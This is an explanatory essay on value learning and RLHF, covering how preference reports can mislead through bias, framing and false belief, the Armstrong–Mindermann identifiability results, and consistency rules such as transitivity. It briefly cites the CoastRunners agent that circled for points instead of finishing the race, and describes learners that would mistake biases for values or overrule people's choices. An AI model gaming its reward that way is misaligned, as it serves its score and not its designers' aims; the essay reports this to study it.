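# Which human preference reports to discount as biased when learning values

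## Preference reports and the ways they can mislead

Value learning is the part of AI research that infers what a system should aim at from what people do and say, so that programmers do not have to specify the aim themselves. It relies on preference reports, which are choices, ratings, comparisons and statements that researchers take as evidence of what a person values. Some reports misrepresent the person's values because people misread questions, get tired, act on false information, or respond more to a question's wording than to its content. A system that treats every report as accurate will learn these errors along with the values. The usual remedy is discounting, which means giving a report less weight than others, or none, but it is hard to decide which reports to discount.

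Researchers turned to value learning because aims are difficult to specify. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an agent trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners. The agent went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

### Learning from behaviour and from comparisons

Inverse reinforcement learning observes people's behaviour and searches for a reward function, a rule that scores situations or actions, that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, searching for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible under a given function. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of the inverse method, in Google Maps. Researchers there fitted a reward function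 with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. It captured how travellers trade traffic and distance against hills, safety and scenery, and it improved the overall quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

*Showing versus Doing*, a paper on teaching by demonstration, describes how a learner can infer a person's reward function from their actions. The learner assumes that a person picks better actions more often than worse ones. For each candidate reward function, it computes how probable each observed action would have been and multiplies these probabilities to get one for the whole sequence. It then uses Bayes' rule to shift belief towards the reward functions that made the sequence likely. Suppose a driver takes the longer road along the coast. That choice would be improbable if she cared only about time, so the learner infers that she likes the view. If she had simply missed her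 turn, the learner would be wrong to treat her mistake as evidence of a preference.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) starts from comparisons that people make on request. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, calls it the dominant technique for aligning large language models and describes it in four steps. First, people called annotators rank alternative outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, if several annotators ranked the same output, the designers combine their rankings, for instance by majority. Third, the designers use the results to train a reward model, which can score any possible output. Fourth, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Some related methods train on the comparisons directly, without a separate reward model.

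*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (Christiano et al., 2017) estimates that 5,000 comparison labels take roughly five hours of human work, or about $36 at the US minimum wage. That is about 3.6 seconds per label, which leaves people little time to reconsider their choices.

Designers already have to decide which reports to trust. The choices Coyne lists include whether to remove annotators who give too many unexpected answers. He finds that technical reports often give only a partial justification for such choices, or none.

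### The standard choice model

Both methods need a rule that connects values to choices. As Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, both assume that people choose approximately, though imperfectly, in line with what they value. For two options A and B the standard form is:

P(A preferred to B) = logistic(β × (r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the values of the two options to the person, and logistic(x) is 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The rationality parameter β (beta) sets how closely choices follow differences in value. At β = 0 the person is equally likely to choose either option, and as β grows without limit, the probability that she picks the better one approaches 1. The formula follows from a more general assumption, that the chance of choosing an option is proportional to e^(β × value).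 With two options, dividing this quantity for A by its sum over A and B gives the logistic form.

Suppose A is better than B by 1. The person chooses A 52.5% of the time when β is 0.1, which is barely more than chance. They choose A 73.1% of the time when β is 1 and 99.3% of the time when β is 5.

Training adjusts the scores r to make the choices people made as probable as possible under the formula. The formula uses only the product of β and the value difference, so choices alone cannot determine both. If 82% of people choose A, the product is about 1.52, which could mean a difference of 1.52 at β = 1 or 0.30 at β = 5. Designers typically hold β constant, according to *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026), which uses 1 as its standard baseline.

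In a model with a constant, positive β, people choose the better option more than half the time, because random errors can shrink that majority but not reverse it. So if something leads most people to choose the worse option, the fitted scores will rank that option higher, and more data of the same kind will only reinforce the ranking.

Horter and colleagues produced this failure on purpose. They built training data in which three of every four labels favoured the answer that a known cognitive bias would produce. On the larger of their two test sets, language models trained with a fixed β answered correctly about 1.7% of the time, against 42.4% before this training. Setting β to 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1.0 made no real difference. The labels were simulated, and three in four is a high proportion, but the same arithmetic would apply to any steady majority of biased labels.

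### Surgery or radiation

A well-known experiment on medical choice shows such a push in human answers. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, recruited 238 outpatients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians. They asked everyone to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy on the basis of statistics. Some respondents read the chances of living and others the chances of dying. The outcomes, per 100 patients, were these:

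| | Surgery: alive | Surgery: dead | Radiation: alive | Radiation: dead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After treatment | 90 | 10 | 100 | 0 |
| After one year | 68 | 32 | 77 | 23 |
| After five years | 34 | 66 | 22 | 78 |

Surgery kills ten in a hundred patients almost immediately, but after five years it has twelve more survivors per hundred than the alternative treatment. The survival wording showed respondents the "alive" columns, and the mortality wording showed them the "dead" columns.

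*Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1986) reports that, overall, 18% of the experiment's respondents chose radiation after reading the survival figures and 44% did after reading the mortality figures. Each person read only one version, but if the groups were otherwise alike, at least 26 people in every 100 would have answered differently had they read the other.

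The effect was no smaller among experienced physicians. Research Live's *New frontiers*, a trade-press article, reports that 84% of the physicians favored surgery under the survival wording and 50% under the mortality wording. Tversky and Kahneman explain the shift by arguing that cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to zero seems a bigger improvement to people than raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%.

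McNeil and colleagues also found that more respondents favored surgery when they knew the treatments' names, and when the statistics gave life expectancy instead of cumulative probabilities. Those shifts are less suspicious than the one between survival and mortality figures, which are supposed to carry the same information. A name adds information, and someone who reads "radiation" may reasonably think of side effects that the numbers leave out.

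Readers may not have taken the same information from the two wordings. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan and found an even larger effect. They also recorded what the students said while deciding. Many who read the mortality version had added the running totals, 10 + 32 + 66, and got 108 deaths among 100 surgical patients. In a second study, the researchers rewrote the figures so that they did add up (10 die during treatment, 22 more within a year, 34 more within five years), and the effect almost vanished.

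The table below gives the share of respondents who chose surgery in each case. The last two columns show how far ahead of radiation a learner would place surgery if it applied the choice model to those shares with β set to 1.

| | Survival wording | Mortality wording | Surgery's lead, survival | Surgery's lead, mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, from Tversky and Kahneman | 82% | 56% | 1.52 | 0.24 |
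| Replication by Macchi and Zulato | 81.3% | 20.0% | 1.47 | −1.39 |
| Their clearer wording | 73.3% | 71.1% | 1.01 | 0.90 |

In the replication the sign flips: a learner trained on one half of the students would recommend surgery and a learner trained on the other half would recommend radiation. Pooling the halves does not help. Together 76 of the 150 students chose surgery, from which a reward model would conclude that people value the two treatments almost equally, a view that fits neither group. (Accounts of the original numbers vary somewhat. Macchi and Zulato quote support for surgery as 75% and 58%, a smaller gap in the same direction.)

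### Five explanations for one answer

Someone who reads the mortality figures and chooses radiation may have made a random error, such as ticking the wrong box. Errors like this, called noise, have no consistent direction, so with enough reports they stop affecting which option comes out ahead. A constant β describes only this kind of error.

The answer may also reflect bias, which is error in a consistent direction. Tversky and Kahneman argue that departures from the rational model are "too systematic to be dismissed as random error". Besides framing, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list loss aversion, anchoring on a number one happens to have seen, and misjudging very high and very low probabilities. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove these biases.

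A perturbation is a temporary state or an outside influence that changes a report. The respondents in 1982 only imagined having cancer, but a real patient may have to answer an hour after the diagnosis, frightened and short of sleep, while a surgeon waits for a signature. Perturbations can cause biases, and Horter and colleagues cite time pressure as a condition that makes biases more likely. But perturbations pass, so the same patient may answer differently a few days later.

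The students who counted 108 deaths had a false belief, but their preferences may have been sound. They wanted the treatment that saves more people and chose the one they thought did so. When Macchi and Zulato asked for reasons in a third study, 53 of the 117 people who chose radiation after reading the original mortality wording cited its long-term results, which are worse than those of surgery.

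Another 44 of those 117 cited its short-term results, which really are better. The researchers warn that the reasons people give afterward can have little to do with how they chose, but at face value this is a sincere preference. A man who wants above all to be alive for his daughter's wedding next month may accept a poorer chance of living five years. Even if his doctor thinks that foolish, it is what he values, and a learner that discounts his answer is learning the doctor's values instead of his.

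Preference reports may be discounted for noise, bias, perturbation or false belief, but not just because the observer dislikes a sincere preference, even an ugly one. Gabriel notes that people sometimes want to harm others, and that being rational and well informed does not rule out such wishes. An AI system may have good moral reasons to refuse to act on them, but calling them biases would misdescribe what the person wants.

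These categories are hard to tell apart in practice. If the student's miscount always favours radiation, the student holds a false belief, but the data look exactly as they would if the student were biased. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's example of people who have lived with deprivation and come to want little, partly because they think they can hope for little. Their reports could reflect a false belief or a modest preference. Whether an unusual answer counts as an error also depends on whom the annotators represent. Coyne argues that a system's designers can treat disagreement among annotators as noise if the annotators are merely standing in for them. If the annotators represent the public, the disagreement may be what the designers need to learn.

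### What to do with a doubtful report

A researcher with a doubtful report can drop it, give it less weight, correct it or ask again. Dropping it is simplest, but dropping every answer to the mortality wording, for example, would also discard the answers of people who chose radiation for its real advantage.

Down-weighting keeps a report but reduces its effect on the reward model, for instance by using a lower β for that report alone. It requires only a rough idea of how doubtful each report is. But it only changes how much reports count relative to one another, so if every report on a question shares the same bias, lowering all the weights equally still leaves the wrong option ranked first.

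Correcting a report means estimating the bias and subtracting it. In the original figures, surgery's lead is 1.52 under the survival wording and 0.24 under the mortality wording, so the wording shifts it by 1.28. The true lead is 1.52 if only the mortality wording biased the answers, 0.24 if only the survival wording did, and 0.88 if both did equally. The percentages fit all three possibilities equally well, so they can't show in which direction to correct.

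Asking people again later works best for false beliefs and perturbations, because by then they may have learned the relevant fact or their mood may have passed. Macchi and Zulato did something similar when they gave new respondents the clearer wording. Asking again takes time, and the wording of the second question can also bias the answer.

The Milan results are decent evidence that a learner should believe the survival answer, because most readers of the mortality figures chose surgery once they could add the numbers up. But Macchi and Zulato call their explanation one of several possible ones, and two earlier studies that avoided running totals disagreed about whether the framing effect persists. The results also don't rule out Tversky and Kahneman's explanation. If ten immediate deaths in a hundred weigh more on people when they are described as deaths, the mortality wording may exaggerate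 a danger, or the survival wording may hide one. A larger sample would make the percentages more precise but would not settle which is happening, because observed behaviour does not by itself separate a person's errors from their values, as Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018.

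## Why the data cannot show which reports are mistaken

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a version of value learning without the practical difficulties, which he calls the easy goal inference problem. The learner has unlimited computing power and a lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It only has to find a reasonable approximation to what the person wants. Christiano thinks this problem remains wide open.

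An imaginary patient's table of choices shows that she would choose surgery after reading the survival figures and radiation after reading the mortality figures. Her doctor can use the table to predict her choices perfectly but still doesn't know which treatment to recommend.

Researchers usually improve a model by making it more accurate. Christiano points out that this stops working when a system has to do better than the person it learns from, because a perfectly accurate model reproduces her mistakes too. To improve on her, the system needs a model of her errors, which determines what parts of her behaviour to keep. He calls this error model "the main affair." Accuracy can't identify the right error model, because either the mortality wording or the survival wording may have misled the patient, and both theories predict the same two answers.

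Christiano accepts that simple error models work in narrow domains such as driving, where people are roughly rational, but doubts they would work for designing a city or running a company. He also doubts that there is a principled answer to what the human brain is optimising. If there were, he suspects it would be something like reproductive success, which isn't what people mean by their values.

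### Planners and rewards

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, turned this difficulty into a set of formal results, which they presented at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018. They describe a person with three objects:

- The policy, π, lists what she does in every situation.
- The reward function, R, gives each action in each situation a score between −1 and 1, and stands for her values.
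- The planner, p, takes a reward function and returns a policy. It contains all her skill and all her biases.

A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the person if together they produce her behaviour π, so that p(R) = π. The learner must find the right compatible pair. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the learner already knows π perfectly, so watching her for longer would add nothing.

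Their Theorem 1 is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives. So a patient's behaviour is compatible with her wanting to live as long as possible, wanting to die tomorrow, or wanting something unrelated to her health. Conversely, for any planner that can produce the behaviour, some reward function will make it do so. A researcher who assumes that people are perfectly rational will therefore always find values that fit, and the fit is no evidence for the assumption.

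Economists face a related difficulty called the identification problem, which Rawat and Rust describe as whether choices fix a unique combination of rewards, beliefs and discount factor (how much a person cares about later rewards compared with immediate ones). Researchers often get an answer by treating some of these as known. They may assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, or study a case where the reward is obvious, such as a tennis server who earns 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise. The first assumption would be wrong for the Milan students who miscounted the deaths. A learner that assumed they had read the figures correctly would have to infer that they valued something about radiation.

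How much damage could the wrong reward function do? Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a bound from work by Everitt and colleagues on corrupted reward signals. Regret, in this technical sense, is the difference between the best result the system could have achieved under the true reward function and the result it did achieve. If any reward function might be the true one, then for every policy the system could follow:

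largest possible regret of that policy ≥ ½ × largest possible regret of any policy

Suppose a system knows everything a patient would ever do and must choose between surgery and another treatment. The right treatment is worth 1 to the patient and the wrong one −1. If the system chooses surgery, its regret could be 2, the maximum. If it tosses a coin, its expected regret is 1, half the maximum, whichever treatment is right. So it can't guarantee anything better than a coin toss. This is a worst-case bound, though, and it covers reward functions that nobody would seriously attribute to a patient.

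### Five accounts of one patient

Armstrong and Mindermann focus on three compatible pairs they call degenerate and a fourth that reverses a person's values. The table applies them to the patient who chose surgery when given the survival figures and radiation when given the mortality figures. Each cell of scores lists the score for surgery first and radiation second.

| Account | Scores, survival wording | Scores, mortality wording | How she chooses | Her mistakes |
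|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values surgery | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Better option after survival figures, worse after mortality figures | Mortality answer |
| Sign-reversed | −1, 0 | −1, 0 | Worse option after survival figures, better after mortality figures | Survival answer |
| Indifferent | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Gives these two answers whatever the scores | None |
| Greedy | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Always takes the highest score | None |
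| Anti-greedy | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | Always takes the lowest score | Both |

According to the indifferent account, she wants nothing, and her answers are something like a knee-jerk reflex. A system that used this account would have no reason to choose one treatment over the other, or to treat her at all.

On the greedy account, the patient is perfectly rational, and she values having surgery when the leaflet gives the number of survivors and having radiation when it gives the number of deaths. This is the easiest error for a learner to make, because it requires no theory of how people make mistakes. *AIs should learn human preferences, not biases* (Armstrong, 2022) summarises Armstrong's work with Rebecca Gorman on the danger that a system trained on behaviour may mistake people's irrationalities for values and then optimise for them.

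Under the anti-greedy account, every choice she makes is a mistake, so a system that adopted it would overrule all her choices in an attempt to help her.

The sign-reversed account flips both the planner and the reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann define the negative of a planner, −p, as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. When −p is given −R, the two minus signs cancel, so it behaves exactly as p does with R. The reversal is absurd as an account of a whole life, because it implies that someone who eats, sleeps and looks both ways before crossing wants to die and keeps failing. But it is a sensible hypothesis about a choice between two treatments, where it means that the patient really prefers radiation and that the survival wording misled her.

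### Simplicity does not settle it

Many learning problems have a result like Theorem 1, and researchers get around it by preferring simple explanations. Infinitely many curves pass through any set of points on a graph, but a scientist who sees ten points in a line will draw a straight line. It seems a learner could do the same here, because a patient who wants nothing but has a reflex for every situation sounds far more complicated than one who wants to live and sometimes misreads a leaflet.

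Armstrong and Mindermann argue that she is actually simpler, at least by the standard measure. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of a thing. Their argument goes like this:

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy from it by applying the planner to the reward function, which takes only a short instruction. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy.
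2. Anyone who has the policy can build the degenerate pairs from it with short instructions. For the indifferent pair, set every score to 0 and let the planner return the policy. For the greedy pair, score 1 for whatever the policy does and 0 for everything else, and let the planner take the highest score.
3. So the degenerate pairs are at most slightly more complex than the policy, which puts them among the simplest compatible pairs.

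The sign-reversed pair differs from the original by two minus signs, so its complexity is also about the same.

However, the proofs depend on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann require a "reasonable" one, in which the operations above add at most a small constant c to a program's length. Ordinary languages probably qualify, since taking the highest score needs only a short loop. But what makes a language reasonable in general is an old open question, and someone could design a language in which the correct pair has the code "0" and every other pair has an enormously long code.

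The theorems also don't rule out that simplicity favours the right answer. "Among the simplest" means within c bits of the minimum, and under the usual simplicity prior each additional bit halves an explanation's probability. If c were 20 bits, the correct pair could be about a million times more probable than a degenerate one without contradicting the proofs.

Armstrong and Mindermann think that simplicity favours the wrong pair, though they offer no proof. They conjecture that any reasonable pair, meaning one that fits human judgements about rationality, is much more complex than the simplest one. One argument is that a reasonable pair must contain a lot of detail about biases. In a well-known anchoring experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to specify how strong this effect is for each person,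 and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

They also argue that much of this detail isn't in the behaviour, because judgements of rationality depend on who makes them. In one study they cite, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Even the order of questions can change how people assess their own values. Their last argument is that philosophers and economists have long searched for a simple route from behaviour to values without finding one. This argument is weaker, as they admit, because people have overlooked simple things before.

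The variation between judges is decent evidence for the conjecture, but the practical problem remains even if the conjecture is false and the correct pair is also among the simplest. A learner would still need some way to choose between that pair and its sign-reversed version.

Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't obviously help either. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also count running time, and the indifferent pair still does well. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex would eliminate the three degenerate pairs, but not mixtures that use different ones in different situations. Rohin Shah, an AI researcher who introduced a shorter essay by Armstrong on the same result, finds the proof suggestive but notes that it is specific to Kolmogorov complexity and doesn't clearly extend to the complexity penalties used in machine learning.

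### What people assume about each other

People identify each other's mistakes all the time. If a bookkeeper adds up a column wrongly, nobody concludes that she values the wrong total. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to human observers as much as to artificial ones, so it may seem to imply that people cannot identify such mistakes.

Their answer is that people must share assumptions that they did not learn from observation. They call these normative assumptions: beliefs about which reward functions are likely, and about what counts as approximately rational behaviour. They compare the situation to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is without some extra premise. The same point appears in the probabilities. To work out how likely a policy is given a reward function, a learner has to add up over all planners:

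P(π given R) = sum over p of P(π given R and p) × P(p)

The term P(p) is the prior probability of each planner, and the sum cannot be computed without it. The standard choice model supplies it by assuming that everyone has the same kind of planner, one that makes random errors at a rate set by β. So the usual methods already make a strong normative assumption. One alternative is to treat people's expressions of regret as evidence that they made a mistake. *Supervised Reward Inference*, a 2025 paper that learns models of behaviour from known rewards, says that methods using behaviour alone inevitably rest on strong assumptions of this kind.

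Asking people doesn't avoid the need for an assumption, because what they say is also behaviour and is already in Christiano's table. In the discussion below Shah's essay *What is ambitious value learning?*, Wei Dai suggests that an AI system first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and then learn the values only from lives of that kind. Shah replies that this also assumes an error model, in which people can be mistaken in anything they do except talk about how they want their lives to go. Dai answers that he is almost certainly mistaken about how he wants his own life to go, too. Another suggestion is to train the learner on a database of known lies and half-truths so that it can ignore them. Armstrong objects in *Normative assumptions* that this is just asking humans again, since somebody has to label the lies and half-truths.

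A commenter on Armstrong's shorter essay thought the problem was overblown. The commenter had used a kitchen knife that morning to make a sandwich rather than to stab someone, and argued that one such example is enough to reject the reversed values and to cast doubt on indifference. A modest number of other examples should then remove most of the dangerous reward functions. Armstrong replied that rejecting any particular reward function is easy, but that a vast number of others are simpler than the right one, and excluding them all amounts to writing the right one out by hand. The two never agreed on whether a few obvious constraints would be enough.

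The critic is right that common sense easily rules out the absurd cases. This requires the normative assumption that people generally don't want to stab themselves, which is hardly controversial. Common sense eliminates the indifferent, greedy and anti-greedy accounts of the patient, but leaves two others. She may prefer surgery and have been misled by the mortality wording, or prefer radiation and have been misled by the survival wording. Assuming that people are usually competent doesn't help decide between these accounts, because under either one she chooses correctly once and incorrectly once.

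Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who can call or fold against Bob. She may want his money, and call because her cards are probably better. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and call because his confident manner suggests that he has the better hand. These two algorithms produce the same behaviour. Someone who could read Alice's algorithm might be able to tell which she was using, but only if they knew what each part of it referred to, and the parts of a brain aren't labelled.

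Even someone who fully understands an agent's algorithm may not be able to tell which of its choices reflect what it wants. Armstrong's shorter essay describes an agent whose entire algorithm is to press one button until an outsider presses a switch, and then to press a different button. The switch could have overridden what the agent wanted, freed it from a constraint, or changed what it enjoys. A doctor faces the same question about a patient whose answers change after starting a new drug.

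### Comparison data and staged failures

Armstrong and Mindermann studied actions in general. Two papers from 2026 reach similar conclusions in more specific settings, even though the extra structure in those settings might have helped.

Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, looks at the pairwise comparisons that engineers use in RLHF. People have limited attention, so a near-even split between two answers can mean that the answers are about equally good, or that the difference is large but hard to notice. Xing's model writes the log-odds of choosing A over B as:

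η + β × (value of A − value of B)

Here β measures how much attention people give the comparison, which can change from one question to the next, and η is a default leaning, for example towards the more familiar format. Comparisons alone, however many there are, can't separate β and η from how much better one option is than the other. Surgery's lead of 0.24 under the original mortality wording could mean that surgery is better by 2.4, with little attention (β = 0.1) and no default leaning (η = 0). Surgery could also be worse by 1, with full attention (β = 1) and a default leaning of 1.24 towards it.

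Uneven attention can also produce a wrong ranking when the majority favors the better option in every pair. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C. In 100 comparisons of each pair, A beats B 51 times, A beats C 52 times, and B beats C 70 times. When every pair is compared equally often, the standard model ranks options by total wins, so it puts B (119) above A (103). B comes out ahead because its advantage over C is easy to see, while A's advantages are hard to see. This matters for language models because a hurried annotator will miss the faults in a subtly misleading answer.

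*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options with unknown success rates and learns from the results. An observer sees her choices but not the results. Suppose an option succeeds half the time, and the user mistakes one failure in five for a success. She then sees a 60% success rate and behaves exactly like an unbiased user whose option really succeeds 60% of the time. Biechy and colleagues prove that with a fixed bias of this kind, no method that uses only her actions can beat guessing.

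An observer can detect confirmation bias, in which people discount bad results more heavily the more confident they already are, by making the user's favoured option fail several times in a row. An unbiased user gives up on the option, whereas a sufficiently confident biased user explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. With enough staged failures, the observer can make the chance of confusing the two arbitrarily small. Whether it could tell them apart without intervening is an open question.

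This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem. The policy in the theorem already includes how a person would react to staged failures, and that policy still fits every reward function. The test works because Biechy and colleagues assume there are only two kinds of user, both of whom want successes and learn by the same rule. Without those assumptions, someone who sticks with an option after ten failures might simply like it.

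### A few labelled examples

So a learner needs normative assumptions, and the practical question is how many. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) describes an optimistic and a pessimistic scenario.

In the optimistic scenario, people label a few examples: this case of anchoring is a bias, people are at least weakly rational, people often don't think of options they have never seen. From these the algorithm forms its own categories of preference, belief and bias, which turn out to match the human ones fairly well. It can then use psychology papers, encyclopedias and novels, which contain far more information about human error than anyone could label. Without the labels, these texts would only be more behaviour to predict. The algorithm might treat them as most people treat a dishonest politician's speech, as something said for a reason rather than as a source of facts.

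In the pessimistic scenario, preferences and biases are too entangled for a few examples to separate. Armstrong argues that anchoring is formally very close to a taste preference, and quite unlike hindsight bias or racial bias. Brains also reuse the same machinery for different purposes, as when moral ideas about purity draw on disgust. An algorithm trained on labelled examples would match the human categories near those examples and go wrong elsewhere. More labels would only move the errors further from the examples, and a smarter algorithm would do no better.

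In a reply to Armstrong, Sammy Martin proposes a way to reduce the number of labels needed. People's actions and approval come from the same preferences, but often through different biases. For example, someone may put off saving for retirement while approving of people who save. A learner could compare the two, treating what they share as preference and where they differ as bias. Martin accepts that this still requires some labelling, and how much it would avoid is an empirical question. The method also fails when a bias affects both actions and approval.

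Today's language models are trained on the psychology literature and can describe the framing effect, which gives some support to the optimistic scenario, at least for famous biases. But models can learn from that literature only what psychologists have settled. Psychologists agree that a choice between surgery and radiation shouldn't depend on whether the leaflet gives survival rates or death rates. If a patient's choice changes with the wording, a learner that accepted this judgment would know that at least one of the two answers is mistaken, but not which one.

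## Using the rules of rational preference to find mistakes

The rule that a choice shouldn't depend on wording is one of several that decision theorists have proposed for rational preferences. These rules are an attractive normative assumption because they only restrict how a person's preferences fit together. They leave open whether she should want surgery or radiation, so a learner can apply them without imposing anyone else's tastes on her.

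### Five rules

- Completeness: for any two options, a person prefers one of them or regards them as equally good. Someone who can't rank tea and coffee, and doesn't find them equally good either, violates this rule.
- Transitivity: a person who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Someone who would rather have tea than coffee, and coffee than cocoa, should rather have tea than cocoa.
- Independence: a preference between A and B stays the same if both come with the same fixed chance of getting some third outcome instead. Someone who prefers tea to coffee should prefer a coin toss between tea and nothing to a coin toss between coffee and nothing.
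- Dominance: a person prefers an option that is better in some respect and worse in none. Someone who pays more than she has to for identical electricity violates this rule.
- Description invariance: a person gives the same answer about the same options however someone describes them. A patient who switches treatments when the leaflet switches from survival to mortality figures violates this rule.

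Zhi-Xuan and colleagues explain that the first three, along with a technical condition called continuity, are axioms (starting assumptions) of expected utility theory. If a person's preferences satisfy all four, we can assign a score to each outcome so that she always prefers the option with the higher expected score.

A reward model gives every answer a single score, so its ranking is complete and transitive whatever data it learns from. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 70% of the time. If the data include each pair equally often, the best-fitting scores are all equal, and the model represents her as indifferent even though she has a clear preference in every pair. A learner therefore has to look for violations in the reports.

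People can easily break independence without noticing. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss a famous example by the economist Maurice Allais, in a version by the statistician Leonard Savage. Someone draws one of 100 lottery tickets, and each gamble pays as follows:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
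| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $0 | $2,500,000 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 1 to gamble 2, and gamble 4 to gamble 3. But tickets 12–100 pay the same in gambles 1 and 2, and the same in gambles 3 and 4. Without those tickets, the two choices are identical. Let $0 be worth 0 to someone, $500,000 be worth 1, and $2,500,000 be worth v. If she prefers gamble 1 to gamble 2, then 1 > 0.10v + 0.89, so v is less than 1.1. If she prefers gamble 4 to gamble 3, then 0.10v > 0.11, so v is more than 1.1, and no value of v fits both preferences.

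### The money pump

The usual argument for transitivity is that other people can exploit anyone who violates it. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a university dean in 1955 with three contracts for a job candidate. Contract A is a full professorship at $5,000, B an associate professorship at $5,500, and C an assistant professorship at $6,000. The candidate prefers A to B and B to C, because the higher rank costs her only a little money. But she prefers C to A, because C pays a lot more.

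She starts with A. She pays the dean $20 to replace it with C, another $20 to replace C with B, and another $20 to replace B with A. She now has the contract she started with and $60 less, and the dean can repeat the trades.

The main weakness of this argument is that a candidate who knows the dean's plan can stop him. She can see that if she accepts B, she will also pay for the last swap and end up with A and less money. She would rather have C than that, so she pays for C and refuses to swap again.

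Gustafsson answers this by moving the payment to the start. The dean first offers to let her keep A for $20 and end the meeting. If she refuses, he offers to replace A with B, and if she refuses that, he offers to replace A with C. She knows all this in advance and reasons backwards:

1. At the last offer she would accept C, because she prefers it to A.
2. So at the second offer she would really be choosing between B and C, and she would take B.
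3. So at the first offer she is really choosing between B and paying $20 for A. If she prefers A to B by more than $20, she pays.

She could have kept A without paying anything by refusing every offer. *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020) had already proposed a money pump for people who plan ahead.

The improved argument assumes that the candidate judges each offer only by what she can still get. If she resolves to refuse all three offers and sticks to it, she loses nothing, although Gustafsson thinks this kind of resoluteness has problems. A person can also be safe from money pumps without having coherent preferences. Infante and colleagues point out that a person who never swaps anything can't be money-pumped, even though what she ends up with depends entirely on what she started with.

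The argument still gives people who care about money some reason to avoid cycles. But as Gustafsson says, it targets the structure of the candidate's preferences, not any particular choice. It gives her no reason to think that her preference for C over A is the faulty one.

### Scanning reports for conflicts

A learner can check for cycles mechanically. For each comparison a person makes, it draws an arrow from the option she chose to the one she rejected, then looks for a path of arrows that leads back to its start. To check description invariance, it groups questions that differ only in wording and looks for different answers. To check independence, it looks for two pairs of gambles that become the same pair once it removes the outcome shared within each, as in Savage's table. It then flags each set of conflicting reports.

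A system has to check for cycles one person at a time, because pooling consistent reports can produce a cycle. Suppose Ann ranks three answers A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cal ranks them C, A, B. Each ranking is consistent, but two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. In the surgery experiment, however, each respondent read only one wording, so checking individuals would find no conflicts. The violation appears only when someone compares the groups.

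Some cycles are noise. Suppose A is better than B by 1 and B is better than C by 1, and a person chooses according to the standard model with β = 1. Her answers about the three pairs will form a cycle about 13% of the time. The learner should therefore repeat the questions and worry mainly about cycles that persist.

When a cycle does persist, the learner has to decide which report to discount, and transitivity is no help. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, then reversing any one of these answers produces a consistent ranking:

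| Answer reversed | Resulting ranking |
|---|---|
| A over B | B, C, A |
| B over C | C, A, B |
| C over A | A, B, C |

The surgery example has the same gap, since changing either answer would satisfy description invariance. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted $7.12 to give it up, while students who could choose between a mug and money typically valued it at $3.12. Both groups could leave with either the mug or the money, so the difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show that $7.12 is too high or that $3.12 is too low.

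Dominance is the only one of these rules that a single report can violate. If two suppliers sell identical electricity, choosing the more expensive one is a mistake. But the learner can apply this rule only if its model of people already includes a preference for paying less.

The learner could look for the fewest answers to reverse that would remove every cycle. This gives good evidence about which reports are wrong if mistakes are rare and unrelated, but it can mislead when a bias produces related mistakes. Suppose the person with the cycle also prefers B to D and D to A, which creates a second cycle. Reversing her preference for A over B breaks both cycles, whereas any other repair changes at least two answers, so the learner would discount that preference. But if A always appeared last on the screen and she tends to favour whatever comes first, then C over A and D over A may both be wrong,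 and A over B may be the most reliable of the three.

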